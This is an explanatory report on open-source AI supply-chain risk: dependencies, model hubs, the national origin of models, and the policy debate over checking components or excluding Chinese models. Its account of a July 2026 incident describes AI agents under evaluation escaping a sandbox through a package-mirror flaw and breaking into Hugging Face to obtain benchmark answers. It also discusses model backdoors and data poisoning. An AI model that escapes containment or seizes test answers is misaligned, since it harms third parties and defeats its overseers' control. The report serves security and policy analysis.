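# Supply-chain risk in open-source AI: libraries, models and datasets maintained across many countries

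## What an AI system is built from and how it inherits risk

The supply chain of an AI system is all the software, models and data used to build and run it, together with the people and services behind them. Much of this is free to download. A company that puts a chatbot on its website usually writes a small amount of code itself and takes the rest from volunteers, university groups, start-ups and large technology firms in many countries. Most of them have no contract with the company and do not know that it uses their work. If one of their components has a fault, the chatbot may have it too.

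Firms and governments disagree about how to deal with this dependence. Part of the disagreement is about nationality, because since 2025 the most downloaded new models have come from China, while most of the sites that distribute them are American.

### Libraries, models and datasets

A *library* is ready-made code that programmers call from their own programs. If a program cannot work without a library, that library is a *dependency* of the program. Libraries have dependencies of their own, so installing one library often brings in dozens. Those installed only because another dependency needs them are *transitive dependencies*. "Upstream" means towards the things that went into a component, and "downstream" means towards the things people make with it.

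An open-source library has one or more *maintainers*, people with the right to approve changes and publish new versions. They publish to a *package registry*, a public service that stores the versions for download. Examples are PyPI for Python, the main language of AI work, and npm for JavaScript.

An AI *model* consists mainly of *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it does. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step against a *dataset*, a collection of text, images or other examples that often comes from the web. Users get models and datasets from a *model hub*, chiefly Hugging Face. By the end of July 2026 the site held 2.96 million public model repositories and more than a million datasets, according to a Chinese article on the hub's summer review, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (Wallstreetcn 华尔街见闻, 2026).

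Many of those models are *derivative models*, made from existing ones. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Merging combines the weights of several models without new training. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Quantisation, a common form of compression, stores each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A merged model inherits from every model that went into it, so a model's ancestry can have many branches.

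"Open" means different things for software and for AI models. Open-source software comes with its source code, the text its developers read and edit, under a licence that lets anyone study, change and share it. An *open-weight* model comes with its weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, but usually without the data that produced them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, has a separate definition for AI that also asks for a "data recipe", an account of the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes one. Mozilla also describes a more open release, in which a Swiss public consortium published its model's weights, data and training code. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that public availability need not amount to meaningful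 openness.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates "symbolic" artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from "trained" ones, such as weights. The difference matters to anyone checking a component, because an engineer can work out how a script behaves by reading it but can learn almost nothing about a model's behaviour by reading its weights.

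### One chatbot, part by part

Suppose an insurer in Dublin wants a chatbot that answers questions about its policies and runs on its own machines, so that customers' details stay there. (The people in this example are invented, but the software is real.) The insurer finds a suitable file on Hugging Face. The file is derived from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but Alibaba did not upload it. A developer in Brazil fine-tuned a Qwen model on a public dataset of customer-service conversations, and a hobbyist in Poland then quantised that version so that it would run on a single graphics card.

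Alibaba maintains the original model. The insurer can download that model's weights too and test them with as many questions as it likes, but it cannot see the data Alibaba trained them on.

The Brazilian developer maintains the fine-tuned version, and a university group might maintain the dataset of conversations. If the dataset is public, the insurer can read it but cannot confirm that the model was fine-tuned on that dataset alone, because two runs of the same training do not give identical weights.

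The Pole's step, quantisation, is easier to check. Cesarano and Monperrus class it as deterministic, meaning the same input and settings should give the same output, so the insurer could in principle repeat the compression and compare the two files. The insurer would also have a reason to test the compressed model, because quantisation can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning, which are common in insurance.

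Models often reach users through people like these two. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) reports that models from independent or unaffiliated developers made up 39% of downloads in 2025, up from about 17% before 2022. It says that individuals and small groups compress, adapt and redistribute other developers' models, which influences what typical users can run.

A model file needs other software to answer requests. The insurer runs it with vLLM, an open-source server that began in a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and now has contributors at many companies and universities. The insurer places LiteLLM, a gateway library from the start-up BerriAI, in front of vLLM. LiteLLM passes each question to the right model and holds the passwords for any outside service the chatbot uses. The insurer's engineers can read the public source code of both libraries, but the package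 that PyPI delivers can differ from that code. Early in 2026 attackers published a LiteLLM release with a hidden backdoor that stole such passwords. Both libraries run on top of Nvidia's graphics drivers and computing software, much of it closed, whose updates can change a model's numerical results even when the model file stays the same.

So the insurer can read nearly all the code and very little of the model, and nobody in the chain owes it anything. Beykou (2026), in RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, calls such arrangements "grey zones", where the user lacks leverage over suppliers, each supplier can fairly say it is one link among many, and regulators struggle to set enforceable rules across borders. Many organisations lack even the list of components that the insurer has. In Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by a British innovation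 company and an Oxford University research centre, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations filled in the survey, and they were self-selected, so the figure is more useful as an illustration than as an estimate.

### How much code comes along

Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tried to measure the software side of the chain. They first listed the jobs that an AI system needs done, from collecting data through training to serving answers and logging errors. They then used a language model to help gather candidate open-source projects for each job, and kept only those whose use in real products they could confirm from a primary source, such as an engineering blog. This left 48 projects, each fixed at one released version. For each project, they followed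 the dependencies through its programming language's package manager and counted lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines.

The 48 projects declare 4,664 dependencies, and including transitive dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of their own code, and the packages add another 309 million, or nearly four lines for every line in the projects. Together they come to about 392 million lines.

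These figures describe a reference collection that no ordinary company runs in full. The Dublin chatbot would need only a few of the 48 projects, and much of the code in each package would never execute. The count also leaves out some things that every system needs. The researchers did not follow transitive dependencies for components in C and C++, the languages of much performance-critical AI code, and the dependency graph omits the operating system and graphics drivers that programs load while running. The ratio of chosen to unchosen code probably carries over to other systems better than the totals do, though it would also vary.

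Of the 82.6 million lines of code in the chosen projects, 51 million belong to general infrastructure, such as tools for packaging, deployment and monitoring, that any large software service might use. A policy that covered only AI models would miss most of this code.

### How projects keep the models they adopt

Software teams have decades of practice in updating libraries. To find out whether they treat models the same way, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, examined 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that load models from Hugging Face. They extracted the model names from each release's code and compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases, starting when each project first used a model.

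The models changed in 14.4% of the pairs and the libraries in 38.1%. Of the 1,426 changes to models, 88.6% were additions, 8.3% were removals and 3.1% replaced one model with another. Of the library changes, 38.9% were updates to a newer version. The researchers could rarely identify such updates for models, because few model names contain a version number. In projects whose number of models grew, the median project ended with twice as many as it had at first adoption; the corresponding growth for libraries was 1.29 times. Developers seldom recorded why they removed a model, and only 16.8% of removals had any documentation.

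Developers added some models to test others. Where they gave a reason for a change, about a third of the changes came from gaps in testing, such as the need for a second model whose output they could compare with that of the one in use. The researchers found no counterpart among libraries. This fits the point about inspection, because a developer who cannot read a component has to test it by observing how it behaves.

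The count of additions includes cases where a project reused a model it already had in a new place in its code, so the number of distinct models grew more slowly. The method also misses models named in configuration files. The sample favours mature, active Python projects, which are presumably better maintained than most.

The finding on versions matters most for security. A developer can "pin" a model by telling the program to load one exact revision from the hub. Earlier research cited by Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that only 12% of projects do this, and they saw the same pattern in their own data. Without a pin, a program that downloads its model again gets whatever the publisher currently offers under that name. The publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, can then alter the finished product without changing the project's own code.

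### Where the parts come from

The best figures on geography concern model downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) compiles Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and adds the developer's country where it could be identified. The table below shows 2025 downloads of models in their first year after release, as reproduced from that project in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

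| Origin of the developer | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- |
| China | 44.2% |
| United States | 27.9% |
| Individual users | 13.9% |
| International or online groups | 7.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2.7% |
| Germany | 2.4% |
| Switzerland | 0.5% |
| France | 0.5% |
| Israel | 0.3% |
| Spain | 0.1% |

The United States still had over 60% of the market at the end of 2022, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face reports a 41% share for China over the year to March 2026. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 leading open language models, find that China overtook the United States in the summer of 2025 and that its lead has grown since.

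Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because automated tests repeatedly fetch the same small models, but other measures also show Chinese models leading among open-weight models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, were open-weight, and Mozilla reports that seven of the eight were Chinese. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that Chinese models, mostly Qwen, account for 60.5% of open-weight use among research papers that rely on a single model family.

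A country table also doesn't show which earlier models a model was built from. The Polish hobbyist's file would probably fall under "individual users", although nearly everything in it comes from Alibaba. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, reports a South Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% had a Chinese base model, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a South Korean one. According to Wallstreetcn, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters (weights) that American developers released in the first seven months of 2026 were also adapted from Chinese ones. A few years earlier, by contrast, many Chinese laboratories started by building on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta,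 according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

Older American models are also still widely used. In the 323 projects studied by Banyongrakkul and colleagues, developers most often added bert-base-uncased, a small language model that Google released in 2018. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Claims of Chinese dominance are therefore much more accurate for recent, general-purpose language models than for all the models used in existing software.

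The distribution services are far more concentrated. The Python Software Foundation, an American non-profit, runs PyPI; GitHub, a subsidiary of Microsoft, runs npm; and Hugging Face is an American company with French founders. China has its own hubs, including Alibaba's ModelScope. Much less is known about the people who write the libraries. Maintainers need an email address to open a PyPI account but do not have to state their nationality, and no count of library maintainers by country seems to be as good as the figures for models.

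Language is the nearest substitute for a dataset's country of origin, but it reveals little about who compiled the dataset, since a team in Beijing or Berlin can easily publish one in English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the volume on Hugging Face and Chinese-language ones 1.0%.

### Four ways to inherit risk

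An *accidental flaw* is a maintainer's mistake that passes to everyone downstream. A flaw in a library is usually fixed with an update, which helps only those who install it. Flaws in models and data can be harder to notice. When two parts do not fit together, ordinary software often stops with an error message, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an AI system tends to keep running and give somewhat worse answers.

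*Deliberate tampering* means altering a component to harm or spy on its users. An attacker may steal a maintainer's password and publish a malicious version. Attackers may also use *data poisoning*, which means placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves, perhaps by giving it a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Beykou compares an attack on a popular software package to swapping the bolts in a trusted warehouse for defective ones, which then go into every product. The risk of tampering also complicates updating, the usual remedy for accidental flaws. If the Dublin insurer installs every update on the day it appears, it fixes known flaws quickly but takes in a malicious release just as quickly. Waiting would avoid some attacks but leave the known flaws open for longer.

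*Unknown or unlawful origin* is a defect in *provenance*, the record of where a component came from, who made it and what they did to it. A component with this defect may still work perfectly. Developers used LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned pictures, to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 cases of child sexual abuse material in it. The Observatory recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but nobody had a list of those models. Updating the dataset does not fix this kind of problem, because removing a file does not change the models already trained on it.

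*Withdrawal of supply* happens when a maintainer quits, a company changes its licence, a hub removes a file or a government bans the trade. Its effect depends on how the user gets the component. A model that runs on someone else's servers can become unavailable overnight, while weights on the insurer's own disk keep working but the insurer stops getting corrections and new versions. Developers have so far seldom cited withdrawal as a reason for a change, with new access rules or usage policies accounting for three of the 328 changes that Banyongrakkul and colleagues could trace to an explicit reason. That sample is little help in predicting what would happen if a government cut off a major supplier.

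A careless mistake can come from any country. Tampering and withdrawal can also happen on a government's orders, and supporters of three responses disagree in large part over how much weight to give that possibility. The first response is to keep the supply chain global and check every component, whoever made it, with tools such as *signing* (a cryptographic proof of who published a file and that it has not changed since) and a *bill of materials* (a machine-readable list of everything in a product). The second is *exclusion by origin*, or refusing components because of the country or company that made them. The third is *self-sufficiency*, in which a country or region builds and maintains its own supply of the components it depends on.

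## The case for a global supply chain with every component checked

Supporters of a global AI supply chain would rather test components, publish their flaws and pay for repairs than judge components by their country of origin.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) takes this view of software. It is part of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. OpenSSF calls open-source software "a digital public good" that people in a global ecosystem should be able to trust, and its chief security architect, Christopher Robinson, said in one of its press releases that open source is "global by design." Hugging Face applies much the same reasoning to models.

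Some writers who regard China as a serious threat also oppose a blanket ban. Fedasiuk (2026), a former State Department adviser on China, proposes minimum security standards for all models in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*. A contributor to Just Security wants more testing of Chinese models and direct American action to weaken the companies that make them. An Atlantic Council commentary calls for shared standards with European and other democratic allies, a narrower goal than OpenSSF's. Some of these writers would accept a good deal of restriction short of a ban.

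### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that people can judge a component by its own properties. Many of the tools for checking libraries already exist. OpenSSF publishes a security baseline for open-source projects, and the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* reports that dozens of projects met it during a 2026 campaign. They also published their first formal threat models, which set out what an attacker might try. Signing and bills of materials help users confirm which version they have. For models, Fedasiuk suggests a certificate for weights, like the ones Underwriters Laboratories gives to electrical goods, and minimum scores on standard safety tests for any model that American cloud companies distribute. His thresholds would apply to models from every country, but he expects them to exclude many Chinese models.

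Open components also give users control that a hosted service does not. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and 23 other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined within days. Anthropic had not signed when Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) appeared. The signatories overstate the benefit when they write that anyone can "inspect" an open-weight model, because nobody can interpret its weights. A stronger advantage is that users can run the model themselves. Fedasiuk points out that a program calling DeepSeek's hosted service can send up to 100,000 words per request to servers in China, where the law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. A company running a DeepSeek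 model on its own machines need not send any data out. He would therefore bar federal contractors from using models that process data on servers in hostile countries, or on servers those countries can access, but would leave the downloaded weights legal.

Advocates also argue that many reviewers find more flaws than a few do. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes software security as a race to detect a flaw, verify it, coordinate a response and get the patch to users. In a closed project, one vendor does all of this, and if it is slow, nobody else can step in. Hugging Face adds that secrecy protects closed code less than it used to, because AI tools help attackers work out how a compiled program operates without its source code.

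Some evidence suggests that strong tools for reviewing code are spreading. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its flaw-finding model Claude Mythos to a small group of organisations. Within weeks, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results with older open-weight models that anyone could download. Attackers can use these models too, so wider access helps defenders only if somebody runs the tools on the right code and fixes the flaws they find.

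Finally, advocates consider nationality a poor predictor of who will attack. Developers can work anonymously, and an intruder can publish through a trusted maintainer's account. Fedasiuk also doubts that a ban could work. Dozens of sites carry copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, and a ban broad enough to cover every model of Chinese origin would include thousands of derivatives whose developers have no connection with Chinese security services. Those developers include the Brazilians and Poles behind the Dublin insurer's chatbot.

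### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Advocates of openness often cite a break-in at Hugging Face. In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, able to take actions with software tools, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. They could install software packages only through an internal server that kept copies from the public registries.

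On 8 July agents began using a previously unknown flaw in that server, a piece of supply-chain software, to escape to the internet. OpenAI concluded that they then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. In its later technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The agents got in partly by uploading a malicious dataset, which the hub's servers processed automatically. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to passwords and a limited amount of internal data.

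Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company disclosed it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible. It found no evidence that the attacker had altered any public model or dataset, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

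To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's security team first tried leading American models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, through their providers' paid services. The logs contained working attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own hardware, which kept the logs and the stolen passwords in them on its machines during the analysis. The team used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the timeline, identify which passwords the attacker had accessed and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

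The case supports the claim about nationality. The attack came from the test environment of a prominent American company, and nobody had ordered it. A ban on Chinese components would not have prevented the break-in and would have denied Hugging Face the model it used to investigate. But one accident is weak evidence about how often attacks come from each country, or about what a hostile government would do with a component its own companies supply.

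Hugging Face needed a capable model without a provider's filter, and an equally good American open-weight model would have worked. Better access to closed models might also help, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders. Hugging Face writes that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to have their own model "vetted and ready" before an incident, but does not say how it vetted GLM-5.2.

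Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in a CBS News interview (*Transcript*, 2026) that the company had used Nvidia's modified version of the Chinese model, and that the freedom to modify, host and run open models helps make them safe "wherever they come from". Modification is weak protection against a backdoor, because Nvidia's version is built from Z.ai's weights and would probably keep any hidden behaviour that Nvidia had not found. The way Hugging Face used the model gave it better protection, since the data stayed on its own machines and its staff could compare the model's account of the attack with the logs.

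Open weights also help attackers. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models because they are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in security work. He concedes that people can quickly remove a model's safeguards, and he expected open-weight models to be capable of a Hugging Face-style attack before long. He notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The signatories of the open-weights letter accept that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

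### Dependence on one hub

The intrusion exposed a weakness in the distribution of open-weight models similar to the single points of failure that Hugging Face and its allies warn about in closed vendors. A large part of the world's open-weight models passes through one company's servers. If the agents had wanted to alter popular models, and their access had allowed it, the changes could have reached every program that loads those models without pinning a version. Users who had already recorded a file's cryptographic fingerprint could have detected the change, but those downloading a model for the first time would have had nothing to compare it with.

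Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion and promised to keep the platform open. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year earlier because its founders wanted to keep the platform independent. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

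Checking each component does not remove this dependence. Users can reduce it by keeping their own copies and using other hubs, and weights are easier to copy than a factory or a chip. But a hub also scans uploads, removes malicious ones and decides what counts as a security problem. Fedasiuk complains that Hugging Face declined in 2025 to treat a reported weakness in a common type of model file as a security issue, which left the checking to users. He wants the government to set binding security requirements for model hubs.

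### Paying for upkeep

Some advocates put maintenance ahead of inspection, because finding a flaw is of little use if nobody has time to fix it. Maintainers "are struggling without support from those that use their software", according to an interview in the Continuous Delivery Foundation's *Q&A* (2026). AI has added to their work by making flaws much faster to find.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF and a sister project, Alpha-Omega, manage the money and work directly with maintainers. GitHub also added $5.5 million in funding and cloud-computing credits to its own Secure Open Source Fund, according to Particle.news' *Tech Giants Commit $12.5 Million to Linux Foundation Effort*. Split equally among the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted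 behind 48 AI projects, the $12.5 million would provide a one-time payment of about $1,100 per package. The programmes will presumably concentrate on the most important projects, but the sum is still small. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* quotes a statement from the announcement conceding that "grant funding alone" will not solve the problem.

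Package registries also need steady income. According to OpenSSF, its governing board and several large companies committed in 2026 to supporting sustainable ways of funding them. Some funding for open-source work is public. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, pays developers to maintain widely used open-source components.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, could open another route to funding. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) presents a proposal based on the act's provision for voluntary security attestations. An open-source project would supply standardised information about its security, manufacturers would use it to meet their legal duty to check components, and the project could receive long-term funding in return. Unlike one-off grants, this would tie payment to use, but it depends on manufacturers being willing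 to pay for work they now get free.

### The objection from unreadable weights

Opponents reply that checking works for code but not for models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in a report on Chinese models that their behaviour and security properties can "differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Fedasiuk largely agrees, writing that a model can pass leading safety tests and still contain a backdoor, and that no certificate can guarantee it has none.

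He answers that standards can still "raise the cost of poisoning enough to deter casual threat actors", and that law should establish who is accountable when a more capable attacker succeeds. He also treats the difficulty as common to all AI, since American weights are as unreadable as Chinese ones and outsiders can plant poisoned material on the web for any developer to collect. As a further safeguard, Hugging Face recommends limiting what the model can do by using "semi-autonomous" agents, whose permitted actions people specify in advance and which need human approval for certain steps.

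These replies do not fully answer the objection. If tests cannot distinguish a sabotaged model from a sound one, a cautious buyer has to rely on other evidence, such as the legal power a government holds over the developer. Limits on a model's actions help most when people can check its output, as Hugging Face could with its logs, and less when the model writes thousands of lines of code that nobody reads closely. The case for verification is therefore strongest for libraries and for models in confined roles, and weakest for models that act with broad permissions.

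### Factual claims behind the position

The case for checking every component depends on several claims that evidence could overturn:

- Attackers mostly use methods that have little to do with a maintainer's nationality, such as stolen accounts, and checks catch enough of their work before it does harm.
- Reviewers find serious flaws in the components that matter, and maintainers have the time and money to fix them.
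- Tests and limits on a model's actions keep the damage from hidden behaviour small, even though nobody can prove that a model has none.
- Once a buyer knows how a model performs in tests, its country of origin adds little information about the remaining risk.
- Records of origin are accurate enough for users to know which components they have and which earlier ones those came from.
- Excluding a country's components would cost defenders more, in lost tools and shared repairs, than it would save them in prevented attacks.

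## The case for excluding components from rival states

Supporters of exclusion by origin would keep components from some countries out of sensitive systems even if they pass testing. They argue that tests miss too much, so buyers should also consider which government has power over the developer. Most of the current debate is American and concerns Chinese open-weight models, with little attention to libraries or datasets.

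### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, begin with a comparison to hardware. In 2012 another House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI spread similarly among police forces, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

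The chairmen believe that Chinese AI models are following the same path and will be harder to trace than a radio on a mast. A developer can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. The chairmen write that every such product carries the influence of the model's original developers, who increasingly "answer to Beijing".

The chairmen are less clear about how long removal would take. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises their warning as several years and billions of dollars, but the examples their foreword gives for those figures are Huawei, ZTE and DJI. For models derived from Chinese ones, they write that replacement "can take months of work". The comparison with Huawei therefore fits how models spread better than how hard they are to remove.

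The inquiry began in April 2026 with letters to the rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen charged that the two companies' use of Chinese models would "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). They later added DoorDash, a food delivery company. Smalley reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Over seven months the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records. They also held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics, and received classified briefings. Outsiders cannot check the classified briefings, and three companies chosen by the committees are weak evidence of how common the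 practice is.

The committees reached five findings:

1. Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for their cost, their performance and the ease of customising them, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
3. Much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply their training data.
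4. China distributes open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, with state money behind it, and developers have begun to charge for what they gave away.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The committees make twelve recommendations in five groups: build an American alternative, find out which models are running, share information about threats, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. According to Smalley, they want a bill of materials for AI and a standard for documenting where models come from. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Airbnb could presumably keep using a Chinese model for customer service. Much of this programme would also suit people who prefer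 checking components or self-sufficiency to exclusion.

### The argument from the Chinese political system

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a broader case in June. Its *Red Lines* (2026) covers military and cyber uses, censorship and espionage, and economic dominance. It argues that the greatest risks come from the political system in which Chinese developers work, because the Communist Party does not tolerate independent centres of power and treats AI as a tool of the state.

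CNAS describes two ways these risks reach the United States. The Chinese Communist Party can use AI systems directly, or the systems can spread through open weights and low prices until foreign users depend on them. The second route gives Beijing leverage and spreads security weaknesses abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". CNAS also wants governments to judge Chinese models by their capabilities rather than how far they trail American ones, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if a better one exists.

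*Red Lines* makes six recommendations, none of them a ban. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. When CNAS wrote, the department had published three, all late. The other proposals include security alerts, a classified testing programme, testing guidance for cloud companies and monthly meetings with allies. One can therefore accept CNAS's account of the Chinese state and still conclude that the next step is more testing.

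### Separate reasons for exclusion

Officials and legislators tend to give several reasons at once for excluding Chinese models. Which reasons apply depends on whether the model is used through an app, through a service running on the developer's servers, or as weights on the user's own machine.

A House inquiry concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek collected data on Americans and sent it to China, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. This is a reason to avoid DeepSeek's apps and hosted services, but not weights that a company runs on its own hardware.

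Any download could contain hidden behaviour. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) writes that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). DHS presents this as a possibility, not a discovery. Malware would be ordinary malicious code that runs when a program opens the model file, whereas a backdoor would be in the weights, where it is much harder to find.

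Censorship also persists in downloaded weights, because it comes from training. CNAS finds that the models' alignment with the Party is "deepening with every new model". How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A slanted account of Chinese history would be a serious fault in a school's chatbot but would hardly matter in a program that counts inventory.

*Dependence* concerns future supply. The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe China's approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Exclusion avoids the risk of a cut-off by giving up the supply in advance, which makes sense only if users can find an acceptable replacement.

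*Theft by distillation* is a complaint about how developers obtained their training data. The resulting model could still be safe to use.

The House chairmen also warn that Chinese developers make powerful hacking tools free to everyone. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite intrusions at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is a reason to worry about the release of such models, but barring American companies from using them would not stop attackers from doing so.

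### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

Supporters of exclusion often cite a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that hid where requests came from and got around American companies' regional restrictions. They also say MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

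The agencies' summary and main recommendations do not address whether downloaded Chinese weights are safe. The three recommendations are that American AI developers detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another. A company that already runs Qwen on its own servers can learn from this material how Alibaba may have improved the model, but not whether to remove it. Altering answers could also create a new supply-chain problem, because faults that American developers introduce on purpose might pass into Chinese models that other Americans then download.

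Two arguments link distillation to safety. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that it can strip away guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If so, tests of the finished model should reveal the loss, however its developer obtained the data. A contributor to Just Security argues that extracted capabilities could flow into Chinese military and intelligence systems. That is a stronger reason to stop the extraction, and perhaps to punish the companies, than to remove their models from an American firm's computers.

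Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, called it "not inherently nefarious" and noted that Google uses it to make its smaller Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. The agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to the fraud, scale and evasion. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that China's embassy in Washington has called the American accusations "pure slander".

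### What governments have banned

Most existing measures cover DeepSeek alone and apply only to government systems.

| Measure | Where it applies | What it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas, New York, Virginia and other US states (from 2025) | State government devices and, in some states, networks | The app, and the hosted service where networks block it |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026, section 6604 | National security systems of the intelligence agencies, including those that contractors run | The "application or any successor application or service"; no mention of weights |
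| DHS order (dated July 2026, published October 2026) | Federal civilian agencies, except their national security systems | The app, the hosted service and other companies' products built on DeepSeek; weights probably, but not by name |
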